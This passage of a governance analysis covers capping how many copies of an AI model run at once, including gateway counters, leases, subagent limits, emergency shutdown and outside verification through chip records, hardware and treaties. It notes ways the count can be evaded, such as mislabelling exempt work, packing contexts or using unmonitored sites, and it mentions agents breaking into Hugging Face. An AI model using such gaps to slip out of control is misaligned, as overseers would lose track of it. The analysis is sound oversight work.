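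Legislators could put the method for calculating the cap in the law and let a regulator update the number every quarter. Barnett describes computing budgets that reset each month, or after an audit confirms that nobody has used them for a prohibited purpose. If a cap on copies expired in the same way, legislators would have to specify in the law what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. They could have the cap fall to a lower number, which would favour safety, or keep the old one, which would favour users.

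### Emergency reductions

Quarterly updates to the cap are too slow if a model starts to cause harm, so a regulator could agree on lower emergency caps with each developer in advance. For example, a usual cap of 200,000 copies could fall to 50,000 after a credible warning and 5,000 after a confirmed break-in. The agreement should name who can order a reduction and when the reduction expires, so that a government can't use a brief emergency to restrict a service indefinitely.

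A rule capping the number of running copies should also specify which ones stop first. Most chatbot answers finish within a minute or two, so a provider can quickly reduce the number of chatbot copies by refusing new requests. An agent may run for hours, and stopping it halfway through moving a company's records could itself cause damage. Agents with risky permissions should stop immediately, and others should get a few minutes to save their work. Copies helping to repair damage should keep running unless they are also contributing to it.

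Aguirre's proposal for metered chips could make a reduction happen by default. Each chip could perform only a set amount of inference before it needed a new licence. If each licence covered an hour's work, a regulator could shrink the service within an hour by issuing fewer licences, without relying on the developer to carry out an order. But a fault in the licensing system could cut off a billion people just as quickly, so hospitals and emergency services would need a reserve of longer-lasting licences.

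## Enforcing the cap inside the provider's serving system

A cap works only if software blocks any new copy once the limit is reached. In a commercial service, the obvious place for that software is the gateway, which receives customers' requests and passes them to the running copies of the model. Engineers use the term "admission control" for deciding whether to accept or refuse new work.

### One request from start to finish

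Suppose a model has a cap of 200,000 simultaneous streams, and a customer's coding agent sends it a request.

1. The gateway reads the secret key that came with the request and looks up the customer's account. If another agent started this one, the gateway looks up that parent too.
2. It checks the account's budget, including its rate limits, its spending limit and any limit on how many copies it may run.
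3. It asks a counter for a slot. The counter adds one to the number of running copies if the new total is 200,000 or less, and otherwise refuses. Checking and adding must happen as a single operation, or two requests that arrive together could both take the last slot.
4. A scheduler assigns the request to a replica, which adds it to a batch and starts writing.
5. While the copy runs, the replica keeps renewing the reservation. A reservation that expires unless something renews it is called a lease.
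6. When the answer ends or the customer disconnects, the replica releases the slot and the counter subtracts one.

A customer without a slot either waits in a queue or gets an error, usually 429 ("too many requests"). Because this cap counts streams, an agent gives up its slot whenever it waits for a tool and must get another slot before its next step. Under a cap on agents, it would keep the same slot until it finished the task.

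### Why a rate limit doesn't cap copies

Large providers already carry out the first two steps. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a common method called a token bucket, in which the "tokens" are permits to send requests or use text. In the simplest version, the bucket holds up to B permits and gains r more each minute. Each request uses one permit, and the gateway refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A customer can therefore start at most B + rt requests in t minutes.

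That formula doesn't include how long a request lasts. In May 2026, Ansari found that Anthropic allowed Tier 1 customers to send 50 requests a minute. At that rate, Little's law gives 50 × 2 = 100 requests running at once if each lasts two minutes, and 3,000 if each lasts an hour. A customer who starts with 50 saved permits could briefly have 150 two-minute requests running, although a provider can prevent such bursts by releasing permits one at a time.

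A limit on output tokens comes closer to a cap on copies, because copies use it up only by writing. Anthropic lets a customer on its highest standard tier generate 800,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2. That is enough for about 267 copies to write continuously at 50 tokens a second each, or 1,333 at 10 tokens a second. The tier has ten such limits, each for a different model or group of models, and a customer who used them all could keep almost 5,900 copies writing.

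The published limits also change quickly. By December, the lowest standard tier allowed 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, though new customers may start with less. Providers are free to raise these limits whenever they have more chips or want more sales, and a legal cap would have to remove that freedom.

A limit on simultaneous requests is the commercial feature most like a cap. UbiOps, whose platform hosts AI models, describes two such limits in *Concurrency limits on Services*, one for a whole service and one for each user. UbiOps guarantees that a service never exceeds its total limit, however many replicas it runs on. With a limit of 100 and five replicas, each replica gets about 20 requests, but one may get 21 and another 19. The limit for each user is weaker because it applies to each access key, so a user with three keys gets three times the allowance.

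Customers can also limit how many requests they run at once. Pydantic's *Concurrency* documents a tool for agent developers that reserves and releases slots and reports how many requests are running and waiting. By default the count covers only one running program, so ten programs with a limit of five could together send 50 requests at once. A developer who wants a shared count has to write that part. Global caps have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since keeping one count across many places is much harder than counting copies in one.

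### What software licences teach about leases

Companies have counted running copies of ordinary software for decades. A firm with 200 engineers might buy 50 "floating" licences for an expensive design program. Each engineer's computer requests a licence from a licence server when the program starts, and the fifty-first user has to wait until someone else finishes. FlexNet Publisher, one of the best-known licence servers, dates from 1988. Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* (2023) gives an example with 9,000 licences issued for one feature and 2,100 in use. Administrators can reserve licences for particular users and deny them to others, much as a regulator might reserve part of a cap for hospitals.

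A licence server traditionally runs on the customer's premises, so the customer operates the counter and would benefit from an undercount. An AI provider under a cap would be in the same position. Software vendors deal with this by writing the counting program themselves, and a regulator could require something similar.

Licence servers have trouble when a copy disappears without releasing its slot. Revenera's *Additional license consumed on client reconnection post heartbeat interval* describes one such fault in older versions of FlexNet. A program regularly sends the server a message, called a heartbeat, to show that it's still running. If someone unplugged the network cable for a few minutes and then plugged it back in, the program opened a new connection and took a second licence. When the user closed the program, it returned only the second licence, and the server kept the first one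 reserved.

By default, the server waited two hours before it decided that a program had gone. As a partial remedy, Revenera suggested setting a shorter timeout:

timeout = 2 × heartbeat interval + number of retries × retry interval + 1 minute.

With a heartbeat every 30 seconds and two retries 30 seconds apart, the timeout comes to three minutes. Revenera later let the server set the timeout, so the value no longer depended on each user's program.

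That fault made the count too high, which wasted licences but didn't break the limit. A lease that expires too early makes the count too low and can break the limit, because the counter reassigns the slot while the first copy is still running. To prevent this, the replica has to stop the copy before the counter reuses its slot. For example, the replica could renew every 20 seconds and stop the copy after 60 seconds without a successful renewal, while the counter waited 70 seconds to allow for differences between their clocks. If a server with 700 streams crashed, those slots would be unavailable for a little over a minute, compared with two hours under FlexNet's old default.

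Renewals needn't create much traffic if each server sends one message for all its copies. With 200,000 copies renewing every 20 seconds and 700 copies on each server, this would reduce the counter's load from 10,000 messages a second to about 14.

A short lease also means that a brief network fault can interrupt hours of work. According to Abaqus' *What if the job or session loses contact with the FLEXnet license*, Abaqus, a program for engineering simulations, pauses a job that loses contact with the server and keeps trying to reconnect, by default with no time limit. This would suit a cap on streams well, because another copy could use the slot while the paused one waited.

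The counter can fail too. Revenera's *Resolved issue vendor daemon crashes when LM_A_LINGER configured with TIMEOUT/TIMEOUTALL* reports that, with certain settings, part of the licence server crashed when it took back a licence from an inactive user. A provider therefore needs to decide in advance what happens when the counter is down. If the gateway keeps admitting requests, the cap stops working, and an attacker has a reason to crash the counter. If the gateway refuses all requests, one software fault can shut down the service. Running three counters and requiring two of them to agree on each grant makes both outcomes less likely.

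### Counting across regions

A large provider serves customers from data centres on several continents. Suppose it has ten regions, each admits 200 new sessions a second, and the regions compare their counts every five seconds. If they reach the cap just after a comparison, they can admit another

10 × 200 × 5 = 10,000 sessions

before anyone notices. If the reports take another second to arrive, the number rises to 12,000. Some sessions will end in the meantime, but agents that run for hours won't.

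An excess of 10,000 is 5% of a cap of 200,000, and the provider could allow for it by closing admissions at 190,000. But the same excess is five times the cap of 2,000 that the previous section used as a hypothetical limit on internal use of the most dangerous models. A provider can therefore rely less on counts that are a few seconds old when the cap is stricter.

A provider can avoid exceeding the cap in three ways. A central counter can approve every session in the world. The provider can give each region a fixed share, such as 20,000 slots. Or regions can borrow blocks of slots from a central counter and return the ones they don't need. Licence servers allow a similar kind of borrowing. An engineer can take a licence away on a laptop for a week, and the server removes it from the shared pool until the week ends.

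| Method | Accuracy | Delay before a copy starts | If the link to a region fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions compare counts every five seconds | Up to 10,000 over the cap in this example | Almost none | The region keeps admitting copies and the error grows |
| Central counter | Exact, if every copy stops when its lease ends | One trip to the counter, perhaps a tenth of a second | The region admits nobody, and its running copies pause when their leases end |
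| Fixed regional shares | Never over the cap, but wastes slots in quiet regions | Almost none | Nothing changes |
| Borrowed blocks | Never over the cap if regions stop using expired blocks, and wastes fewer slots | Almost none, unless the region has run out | The region carries on until its blocks expire |

A central counter adds little delay to an answer that takes eight seconds, but a service running 200,000 such answers at once would need 25,000 approvals a second. The counter would receive far fewer requests if each region borrowed slots in blocks of 500. A region that admitted 200 sessions a second would then need a new block only every 2.5 seconds, even if no sessions ended. If ten regions each had one unused block, 5,000 slots would be idle, or 2.5% of a 200,000-slot cap.

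Borrowing is therefore the best choice for a large service, while a central counter is simpler for a small number of long-running agents. With a cap of 2,000 agents that each run for an hour, the counter would approve about one new agent every two seconds. Fixed shares make sense where links are unreliable or governments want separate national limits, though a region at midday might turn away customers while another, where it is night, had thousands of free slots.

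Ansari reports that Amazon's Bedrock service sets a separate quota for each region, while Anthropic applies one quota to a customer's requests whether the customer chooses to have them processed in the United States or anywhere in the world. Anthropic's single quota suggests that a company can keep a count across locations, but it doesn't show how exact the count is.

### Agents that start other agents

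Giving each agent one slot does little to cap the number of running copies if an agent can start a hundred helpers. The three main commercial limits on helpers count different things.

| Product | Limit at one time | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a feature for developers | 3 active helpers by default, with no fixed maximum | The lead agent and helpers that are not active |
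| OpenAI's *Subagents*, settings for its coding agent Codex | 6 open agent threads by default | Agents in other sessions |
| Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* | 25 helpers in a session, including idle ones | Advisers, and agents that a workflow program starts |

The total number of helpers also depends on how many levels deep agents can delegate. If every agent could start three helpers, five levels of delegation would produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 helpers. OpenAI avoids this in its developer feature by applying one limit to the total number of agents across all levels. In OpenAI's Codex, by default, only a session's main agent can start helpers. Anthropic also allows only one level of delegation.

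All three limits apply to a single session or request, and a customer can have many of each. Anthropic allows each organisation to create 300 managed agents, sessions or similar objects a minute. A customer who used the whole allowance for sessions, each with 25 helpers, would have 7,800 agents after one minute. Some of the three limits are also just defaults that customers can change. The limits help customers control costs and organise their agents, but they don't cap how many agents a customer can run.

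The most important gap is that the limit of 25 exempts workflow programs, which an agent writes to run many other agents in phases. Anthropic suggests this feature for most work that needs more than one agent, so it is the feature most likely to create a large team. A provider could close the gap by giving each task an identity that every helper inherits, whichever feature starts the helper, and counting all helpers with that identity against the same group cap.

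### Shutting copies down

When a regulator lowers the cap in an emergency, the provider has to remove running copies as well as refuse new ones. If the cap counts streams, refusing new slots stops most agents at their next step. If it counts agents, the provider also has to stop renewing leases. With the 60-second lease above, this would pause every affected agent within a minute.

A provider could obey an emergency order without destroying people's work by using the kind of pause already built into commercial products. OpenAI lets one agent interrupt another without deleting its context. Anthropic pauses a session's workflows when they reach a spending limit and resumes them if the customer raises the limit.

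Programs that an agent has launched elsewhere, such as on a rented computer, can keep running after the provider stops the model. To shut the agent down fully, the provider also has to close the agent's sandbox and cancel the passwords and keys it was using. The provider can't do this for tools that run on a customer's own machines.

Customers' software also tends to retry after a refusal. If 150,000 copies lost their slots and the program using each one retried once a second, the gateway would receive 150,000 extra requests a second. Error messages can include a waiting time, which a provider should vary so that the programs don't all return at once. Anthropic also has "ramp limits", which stop an organisation's use from growing by more than a set amount each minute. Similar limits for the whole service would help after an emergency and reduce the excess over the cap when regional counts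 are out of date.

### How ready these controls are

Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern models while they run, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 2026, Ansari rated each method as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Fifteen were currently deployable.

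Ansari also considered twelve kinds of adversary, with three levels of capability in each of four roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, its users, and people who retrain it. The table shows the four methods that matter most for a cap, all of which have the top rating.

| Method | What providers offer | Adversaries against whom it is adequate, partial or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
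| Usage accounting | A record of the tokens each request reads and writes | 3, 1 and 2 |
| Account identity | Accounts, access controls and logs of requests | 2, 2 and 2 |
| Rate limiting | Published limits for each customer | 2, 4 and 0 |
| Shutdown | Procedures to slow, suspend or cut off customers and retire models | 2, 5 and 2 |

Each method doesn't apply to the remaining adversaries in its row. Rate limiting gives only partial protection against a deployer with a state's resources, which could run the model on its own machines, and the other three methods give none.

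All four providers publish numerical limits. Anthropic's Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests a minute at the time. OpenAI set limits in six units across six customer tiers. Google allowed between 10 and 10,000 operations a minute on its system for running agents, depending on the operation.

Ansari gives the top rating when a major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use, and warns that this doesn't make the technology a complete control that outsiders can trust. For example, much of the evidence for shutdown's rating consists of policies for suspending customers and notices about retiring old models, and neither shows that a provider could stop 150,000 copies in a minute. None of the twenty methods is a cap on copies running at once.

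The ratings are reasonable but rough. A second person rated seven of the methods, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. The usual statistic for agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, or 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally. Nobody else checked the ratings against adversaries. Ansari also searched the documentation for keywords rather than reading it in full, which matters most for Amazon, whose guide has about 4,800 pages. Still, the finding that large providers identify accounts, count tokens and refuse requests is hardly in doubt. They still lack a reliable count of running copies and a way to give outsiders reason to believe it.

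### Copies that never pass through the gateway

A developer's own researchers may load the weights directly onto research computers, without a customer account or rate limit. A counter at the customer gateway would miss copies run this way. This gap is serious because an exemption for internal tests would have left the agents that broke into Hugging Face outside the cap.

Training also creates copies. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks, called rollouts, software scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour what worked. A training run that worked on 1,000 tasks at once, with 64 simultaneous attempts at each, would have 64,000 copies running, possibly with access to tools. That is nearly a third of a cap of 200,000 and 32 times an internal cap of 2,000. A regulator could set a separate limit for training, but it would need to define training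 strictly so that a laboratory could not relabel ordinary research as training. The weights also change after each round of training, so a rule should treat every version from one training run as the same model. Otherwise the count could restart from zero with each new version.

The law is little help so far. Ansari cites research finding that the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the Act's duties mean for inference.

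Licence servers have the same gap. FlexNet's status report leaves out "uncounted" licences, which programs can use without contacting the server. To include one, according to Revenera, an administrator has to add it to the server's licence file and set the program to request permission from the server. The equivalent for a cap is to move the check from the gateway into the software that runs the weights, so that a replica cannot generate output without a lease. Replicas used for customers, research, evaluations and training runs would then all need slots from the same counter, with a separate limit for each use.

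A cap enforced in the serving system isn't secure against the developer's own staff. Researchers often modify the software that runs their models, and one of them could remove the check on the number of copies, perhaps to make an experiment faster. Putting the check in the chips, as Aguirre proposes, would make it harder to remove. Until such chips exist, a developer could restrict who may load the weights and record every time someone does. Someone outside the company would still need to confirm that the records were complete.

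### Signs that the count is wrong

An operator can find many faults by comparing the counter with other records.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Copies hold slots for a long time but write nothing | Replicas crashed without releasing them |
| One agent has two slots after a network fault | The counter treated its new connection as a new copy |
| The count falls suddenly but the chips stay just as busy | Software released some slots twice, or the counter restarted from zero |
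| The regions' counts add up to more than the central total | A region is still using slots after its lease expired |
| Customers get refusals while thousands of slots are free | Quiet regions are holding blocks they don't need |
| Exempt uses, such as monitors or advisers, grow much faster than the rest | Someone is labelling ordinary work as exempt |
| Demand is well above the cap, but nobody gets a refusal | The gateway has stopped checking |
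| The chips write more tokens than the counted copies could | Some copies are running outside the counter |

Token totals are the most useful check because they don't depend on the counter. At 50 tokens a second each, 200,000 copies can write at most 10 million tokens a second. If the chips are writing 12 million, either the counted copies are running a fifth faster than expected or about 40,000 copies are missing from the count. The operator can tell which by measuring the speed of a random sample of copies. The comparison works only if the token total covers every chip that holds the weights, including those used for research.

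## Checking the cap from outside

A provider can catch its own mistakes by comparing its counter with its token totals, but a provider that wants to cheat can falsify both. Outsiders therefore need evidence that the provider doesn't control, whether they are auditors it pays, regulators with legal powers, or inspectors from a rival state. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides their job into two checks. They must confirm that the computing power they can see is doing what the provider claims, and that none is running where they can't see it. The second check is needed because even a perfect count of the copies in one building would miss any running in another.

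### Records of chip use

The most detailed plan for company records comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They call the records Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, and they propose four steps:

1. The company logs every workload with its chip-hours, type of chip and time window. For customers' requests, the log also holds the access key, the model, the number of tokens and, unless the company has agreed to keep no data, the transcript. For research jobs, it holds the owner, the code and datasets, and links to any agent that started the job or that the job started.
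2. Staff and AI classifiers separate research that improves AI capabilities from everything else. They convert different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and estimate how much capacity sat idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't class as capabilities research.
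4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In the proposal's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean combine the disclosures with a 15% limit on capabilities research, and warn that they aren't very confident in any single detail.

The company must choose the 30 projects in proportion to the computing power they used. If it had mislabelled a tenth of that computing power, there would be a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) that at least one of the 30 came from the mislabelled tenth. But the company writes the project descriptions, so the auditor would have to compare them with the code to detect the mislabelling.

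Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on the system. Two of their main worries are the use of external computing power and the misclassification of capabilities research. Both can happen without anyone explicitly lying, as staff under pressure to meet a target gradually come to favour whatever makes the figures look good. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen think the disclosures would still prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive would want to be sure they didn't contain a lie.

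They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, but estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, because it would still distinguish a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research from one that uses 20%. But it's too coarse for a cap on copies. If the records omitted 6% of the capacity of Colossus 2, they would miss 90,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed earlier, each could run about eight copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, so the missing chips could run 720,000 copies, more than three times a cap of 200,000.

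### From chip-hours to copies

To convert chip-hours into copies, an auditor also needs to know how much the chips wrote and how fast each copy was writing:

copies per chip = tokens written per chip-hour ÷ tokens written per copy-hour.

For DeepSeek's service, this gives 3.86 million ÷ 75,600, or about 51 streams per chip.

Dean and Larsen's log already contains some of what a count of copies would need.

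| Information | In the proposed log | How it helps count copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, for inference and monitoring | Shows which cap applies |
| Start and end of each stream | Only a time window for each workload | Gives the number running at any moment |
| Tokens | Yes, for inference | Allows a comparison with the chips' total output |
| Replica that ran the stream | Only the type of chip | Lets an auditor compare the log with a particular machine |
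| Shared task | Only links between agents and research jobs | Shows which copies belong to one group |

Start and end times matter most, because the number of copies running at any moment is the number that have started minus the number that have finished. A two-week total would hide the peaks. Companies would also have to publish their internal inference separately. Dean and Larsen's example has no category for it, so a reader can't tell how much of the 64% went to running copies for the company's own researchers.

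Sampling the log can't reveal copies that the provider left out of it, so the auditor has to start from the machines. Suppose the auditor picks running streams at random and looks each one up in the log. If a share h of all running streams is missing from the log, the chance that n lookups all succeed is (1 − h)ⁿ. A provider that leaves out 5% of its copies has a 95% chance of getting caught within 59 lookups, and one that leaves out 1% has the same chance within 299. Many streams end within a minute, so the auditor would need a snapshot of every active stream at a moment the provider couldn't predict. If the provider's own software takes the snapshot, the provider can edit it, so many proposals rely on hardware instead.

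### Meters, speed limits and connections

Aguirre's metered chips would stop after a fixed amount of work unless a regulator renewed their licence. Today's AI chips already record some of their own activity, but whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, so a meter that a regulator could trust is still a research project. Even a perfect meter would measure total work rather than the number of copies. Ten copies that each write 50 tokens a second use as much of the allowance as a thousand that each write half a token a second. A regulator could work out the number of copies from the meter only if they all ran at about the same speed.

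Speed limits are easier to build. Nvidia has sold China chips with slower links between them to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek ran its 93,000 streams on H800s, which are chips of this kind, so slower links evidently don't prevent a large number of copies. A limit on a chip's arithmetic would reduce the work it could do, but its owner could run more copies slowly or buy more chips. Aguirre wants to limit the speed of a whole AI system spread over many chips, but how to do that remains unsolved.

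A list of permitted connections addresses that problem by limiting how many chips can work as one machine. Operators can already restrict connections through network settings, but they can also change the settings back. Chips that block unapproved connections regardless of their owner's wishes are still a proposal. A list like this can't be used to count copies, since a permitted group of 16 chips might run a hundred or none. It also wouldn't stop copies from communicating, because a copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces only about 200 bytes of text a second, which it could send over any ordinary internet connection.

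*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes a more general device. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could read all the data and instructions going in or out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key the chip uses to sign its reports. The second processor could also stop the chip if its owner skipped a required update, perhaps every three months, and could enforce rules such as a maximum cluster size or an expiring licence.

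Processors on many chips could combine their reports into one signed statement, for example that a model's training stayed below a set number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The same method could in principle support a statement that fewer than 200,000 copies were running. Each copy has its own context in memory, so this method has the best chance of the four hardware controls of distinguishing ten copies from a thousand. But the processor would have to recognise separate contexts in whatever serving software the provider used, and a provider could evade the count by packing several conversations into one context.

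A regulator shouldn't plan on having such a device soon. The closest existing product is confidential computing, which encrypts data on the chip and lets the chip prove some facts about the software it's running. Petrie and colleagues write that, as of April 2025, versions for AI chips didn't yet work across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel and AMD processors. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their device is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

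### Sensors and cables

Inspectors could also attach their own equipment to existing chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the electric current flowing into a chip and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained undeclared training. This would expose a company that claimed to be serving customers while it trained a new model. It wouldn't count the copies, because the method only separates training from inference. Software that reads a chip's detailed performance counters can reveal more, but one such tool made workloads take 13 to 54 times as long.

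Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a period and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If the data didn't match the fingerprints, the auditor would know that someone had altered it.

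This would make it hard to serve customers secretly, because the answers have to leave the building. It would do less to detect agents working for the company, since they can exchange messages inside the cluster for weeks and send out only a short result. Detecting those copies would require taps on the cables between the machines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a system that could identify each pass through the model by its time and hardware. An inspector who also knew how many streams were in each batch could directly tell ten copies from a thousand. But the paper is a working draft, published to attract corrections, and the system is not a finished tool.

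### Agreements between states

A government would worry about a cap that applied only in its own country if it expected its rivals to keep running as many copies as they liked. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each state can find out if the others comply. Inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or soon, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), but neither is a count of copies.

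Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide strong evidence by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, combined with re-running samples of the declared work
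- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

States could start using the last three layers with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The sensor layer would be particularly useful for checking a cap on copies, because an inspector could use it to compare the work that a data centre declares with the total implied by its power use. If the declared copies accounted for only half of the power, the data centre would be running something else as well.

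Watching key people and relying on whistleblowers would probably work less well for a cap on copies than for a ban on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research, so intelligence agencies could watch many of them. Running extra copies of a finished model takes only a few competent technicians, so fewer people would know about a violation and be able to report it.

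The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They don't trust remote checks alone, because an owner could refuse to update chips that nobody had located. Anyone could still keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) at an unmonitored site.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes an agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. The planners estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and looking for enormous data centres. The monitoring technology would take another year or two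 to prepare.

A survey by a self-described non-expert, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. With today's tools, states can therefore verify a cap of zero copies at a known site much more easily than a cap of 200,000.

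### How many copies could run on unmonitored chips

Each scheme leaves some chips unchecked. In the first three rows, the lower figures are based on eight copies per H100-equivalent, as in the example of a model with 100 billion active parameters, and the higher figures are based on DeepSeek's 51 streams per chip. The figures for *Plan A* are its missing 1.5% multiplied by the 33 million to 167 million agents that follow from Li and Bye's estimate.

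| Scheme | Chips outside the checks | Copies they could run |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | 16 H100-equivalents at each site | About 130 to 820 per site |
| Baker and colleagues' verification layers | Sites too small to count as large-scale, taken here as 1,000 chips | 8,000 to 51,000 per site |
| Dean and Larsen's disclosures | 6% of a company with a data centre the size of Colossus 2 | 720,000 to 4.6 million |
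| *Plan A* | 1.5% of the world's AI chips | 500,000 to 2.5 million |

These estimates are rough because DeepSeek spread its model over units of up to 144 chips, and a 16-chip site would be less efficient. Long contexts would also reduce the number of streams a site could run. A coding agent with a context of 119,000 tokens would need about 24 times as much memory as DeepSeek's average stream, so if memory were the only constraint, a 16-chip site that could run 820 average streams could run only about 34 such agents. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so even a very large cluster could fall outside their scope if it ran for only a week.

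Sites with 16 chips are a manageable problem for a total cap. Each could run 130 copies, so someone cheating would need about 1,540 sites and $770 million of chips to run 200,000 copies, and would have trouble hiding them all. But allowing sites of this size is far too generous for a group cap, because ten of them, with about $5 million of chips, could run 1,200 agents, as many as took part in the July incident. With a smaller model like DeepSeek's, two sites might be enough.

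Scher and colleagues designed the limit to prevent large-scale training rather than this. In such training, chips at different sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains how surprise inspections might find evidence at one site that led to the rest of the network, even if its operators disguised their traffic. But a team of agents needs to exchange only text, so inspectors would have much less to find. A developer could also divide work among several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect developers who split or alter workloads to avoid regulation. But independent copies would be harder to link than the parts of one training run, because they need no contact with one another.

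A government that wanted a strict group cap would therefore have to monitor much smaller sites or prevent anyone from loading the most dangerous models on them. The second option is less intrusive, but it works only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

### Who can inspect today

The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). An evaluation shows what a model can do, but counting its copies requires access to serving records and chips. The AI Act also sets no limit on copies. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks,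 Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think a research exemption puts companies' internal tests, where copies run with the fewest safeguards, out of the Commission's reach.

The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The government could use those standards to require time-stamped records of running copies, which would be the quickest way to start collecting evidence. However, the accord is voluntary, and auditors who depend on a company for their fees have a reason not to scrutinize it too closely.

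California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute disclosures first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where lies carry greater liability. A company could publish its cap in the same way, and the state might then have a case against it if it lied about the number of copies. However, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is small for a frontier laboratory.

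No known treaty gives one state the right to inspect another's AI data centres. Without that right, a rival government would have to rely on intelligence, satellite images and whatever the companies publish, and none of these can show whether a known data centre is running 200,000 copies or 400,000.

### Privacy, secrecy and cheating

People who use AI for medical or legal questions have good reason to object to auditors reading their conversations. Auditors can check a total cap without transcripts by counting copies from start times, end times, model names and random account labels. Checking a group cap is more intrusive because auditors have to know which copies share messages and files, which can reveal how a customer's business works. They could limit this exposure by examining those records on the provider's premises and taking away only the result.

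Companies and governments will also want to protect their weights, software and research. A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. These proofs take far more computation than the steps they check. If a proof took a million times as much, and the provider set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it could prove one step in a billion, or about 168 a day for a service that writes 168 billion tokens a day. If 1% of the declared steps were false, a day of random checks would have an 82% chance of finding at least one. But the proofs only test steps that the provider has declared, so they can't detect a hidden copy.

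A state is harder to check than a company because it can threaten whistleblowers, coach the staff whom inspectors interview, and build secret data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore rely on several layers of verification. If each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the state would escape all six less than 2% of the time. With only the three layers that rely on people, it would escape 12.5% of the time. The real chance is probably higher because those three layers are not fully independent, since a state that can frighten whistleblowers can also frighten interviewees.

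Mistaken accusations are also dangerous. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. It proposes that the two sides test the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. They would also agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends by finding either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. For a cap on copies, a brief excess that matched the known error between regional counters might call only for an explanation, while an unexplained building full of running chips would justify an immediate inspection.

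A government that can see who runs AI agents and switch them off has a powerful tool against its opponents, and some people will fear the inspectors more than the AI. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their agreement could help an authoritarian government, but argue that uncontrolled development could concentrate power even more by leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few people. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept that argument. Baker and colleagues offer a more practical safeguard, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A cap on copies could go further by giving the auditors who count copies no means to shut those copies down.

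## Users who split their work across many accounts

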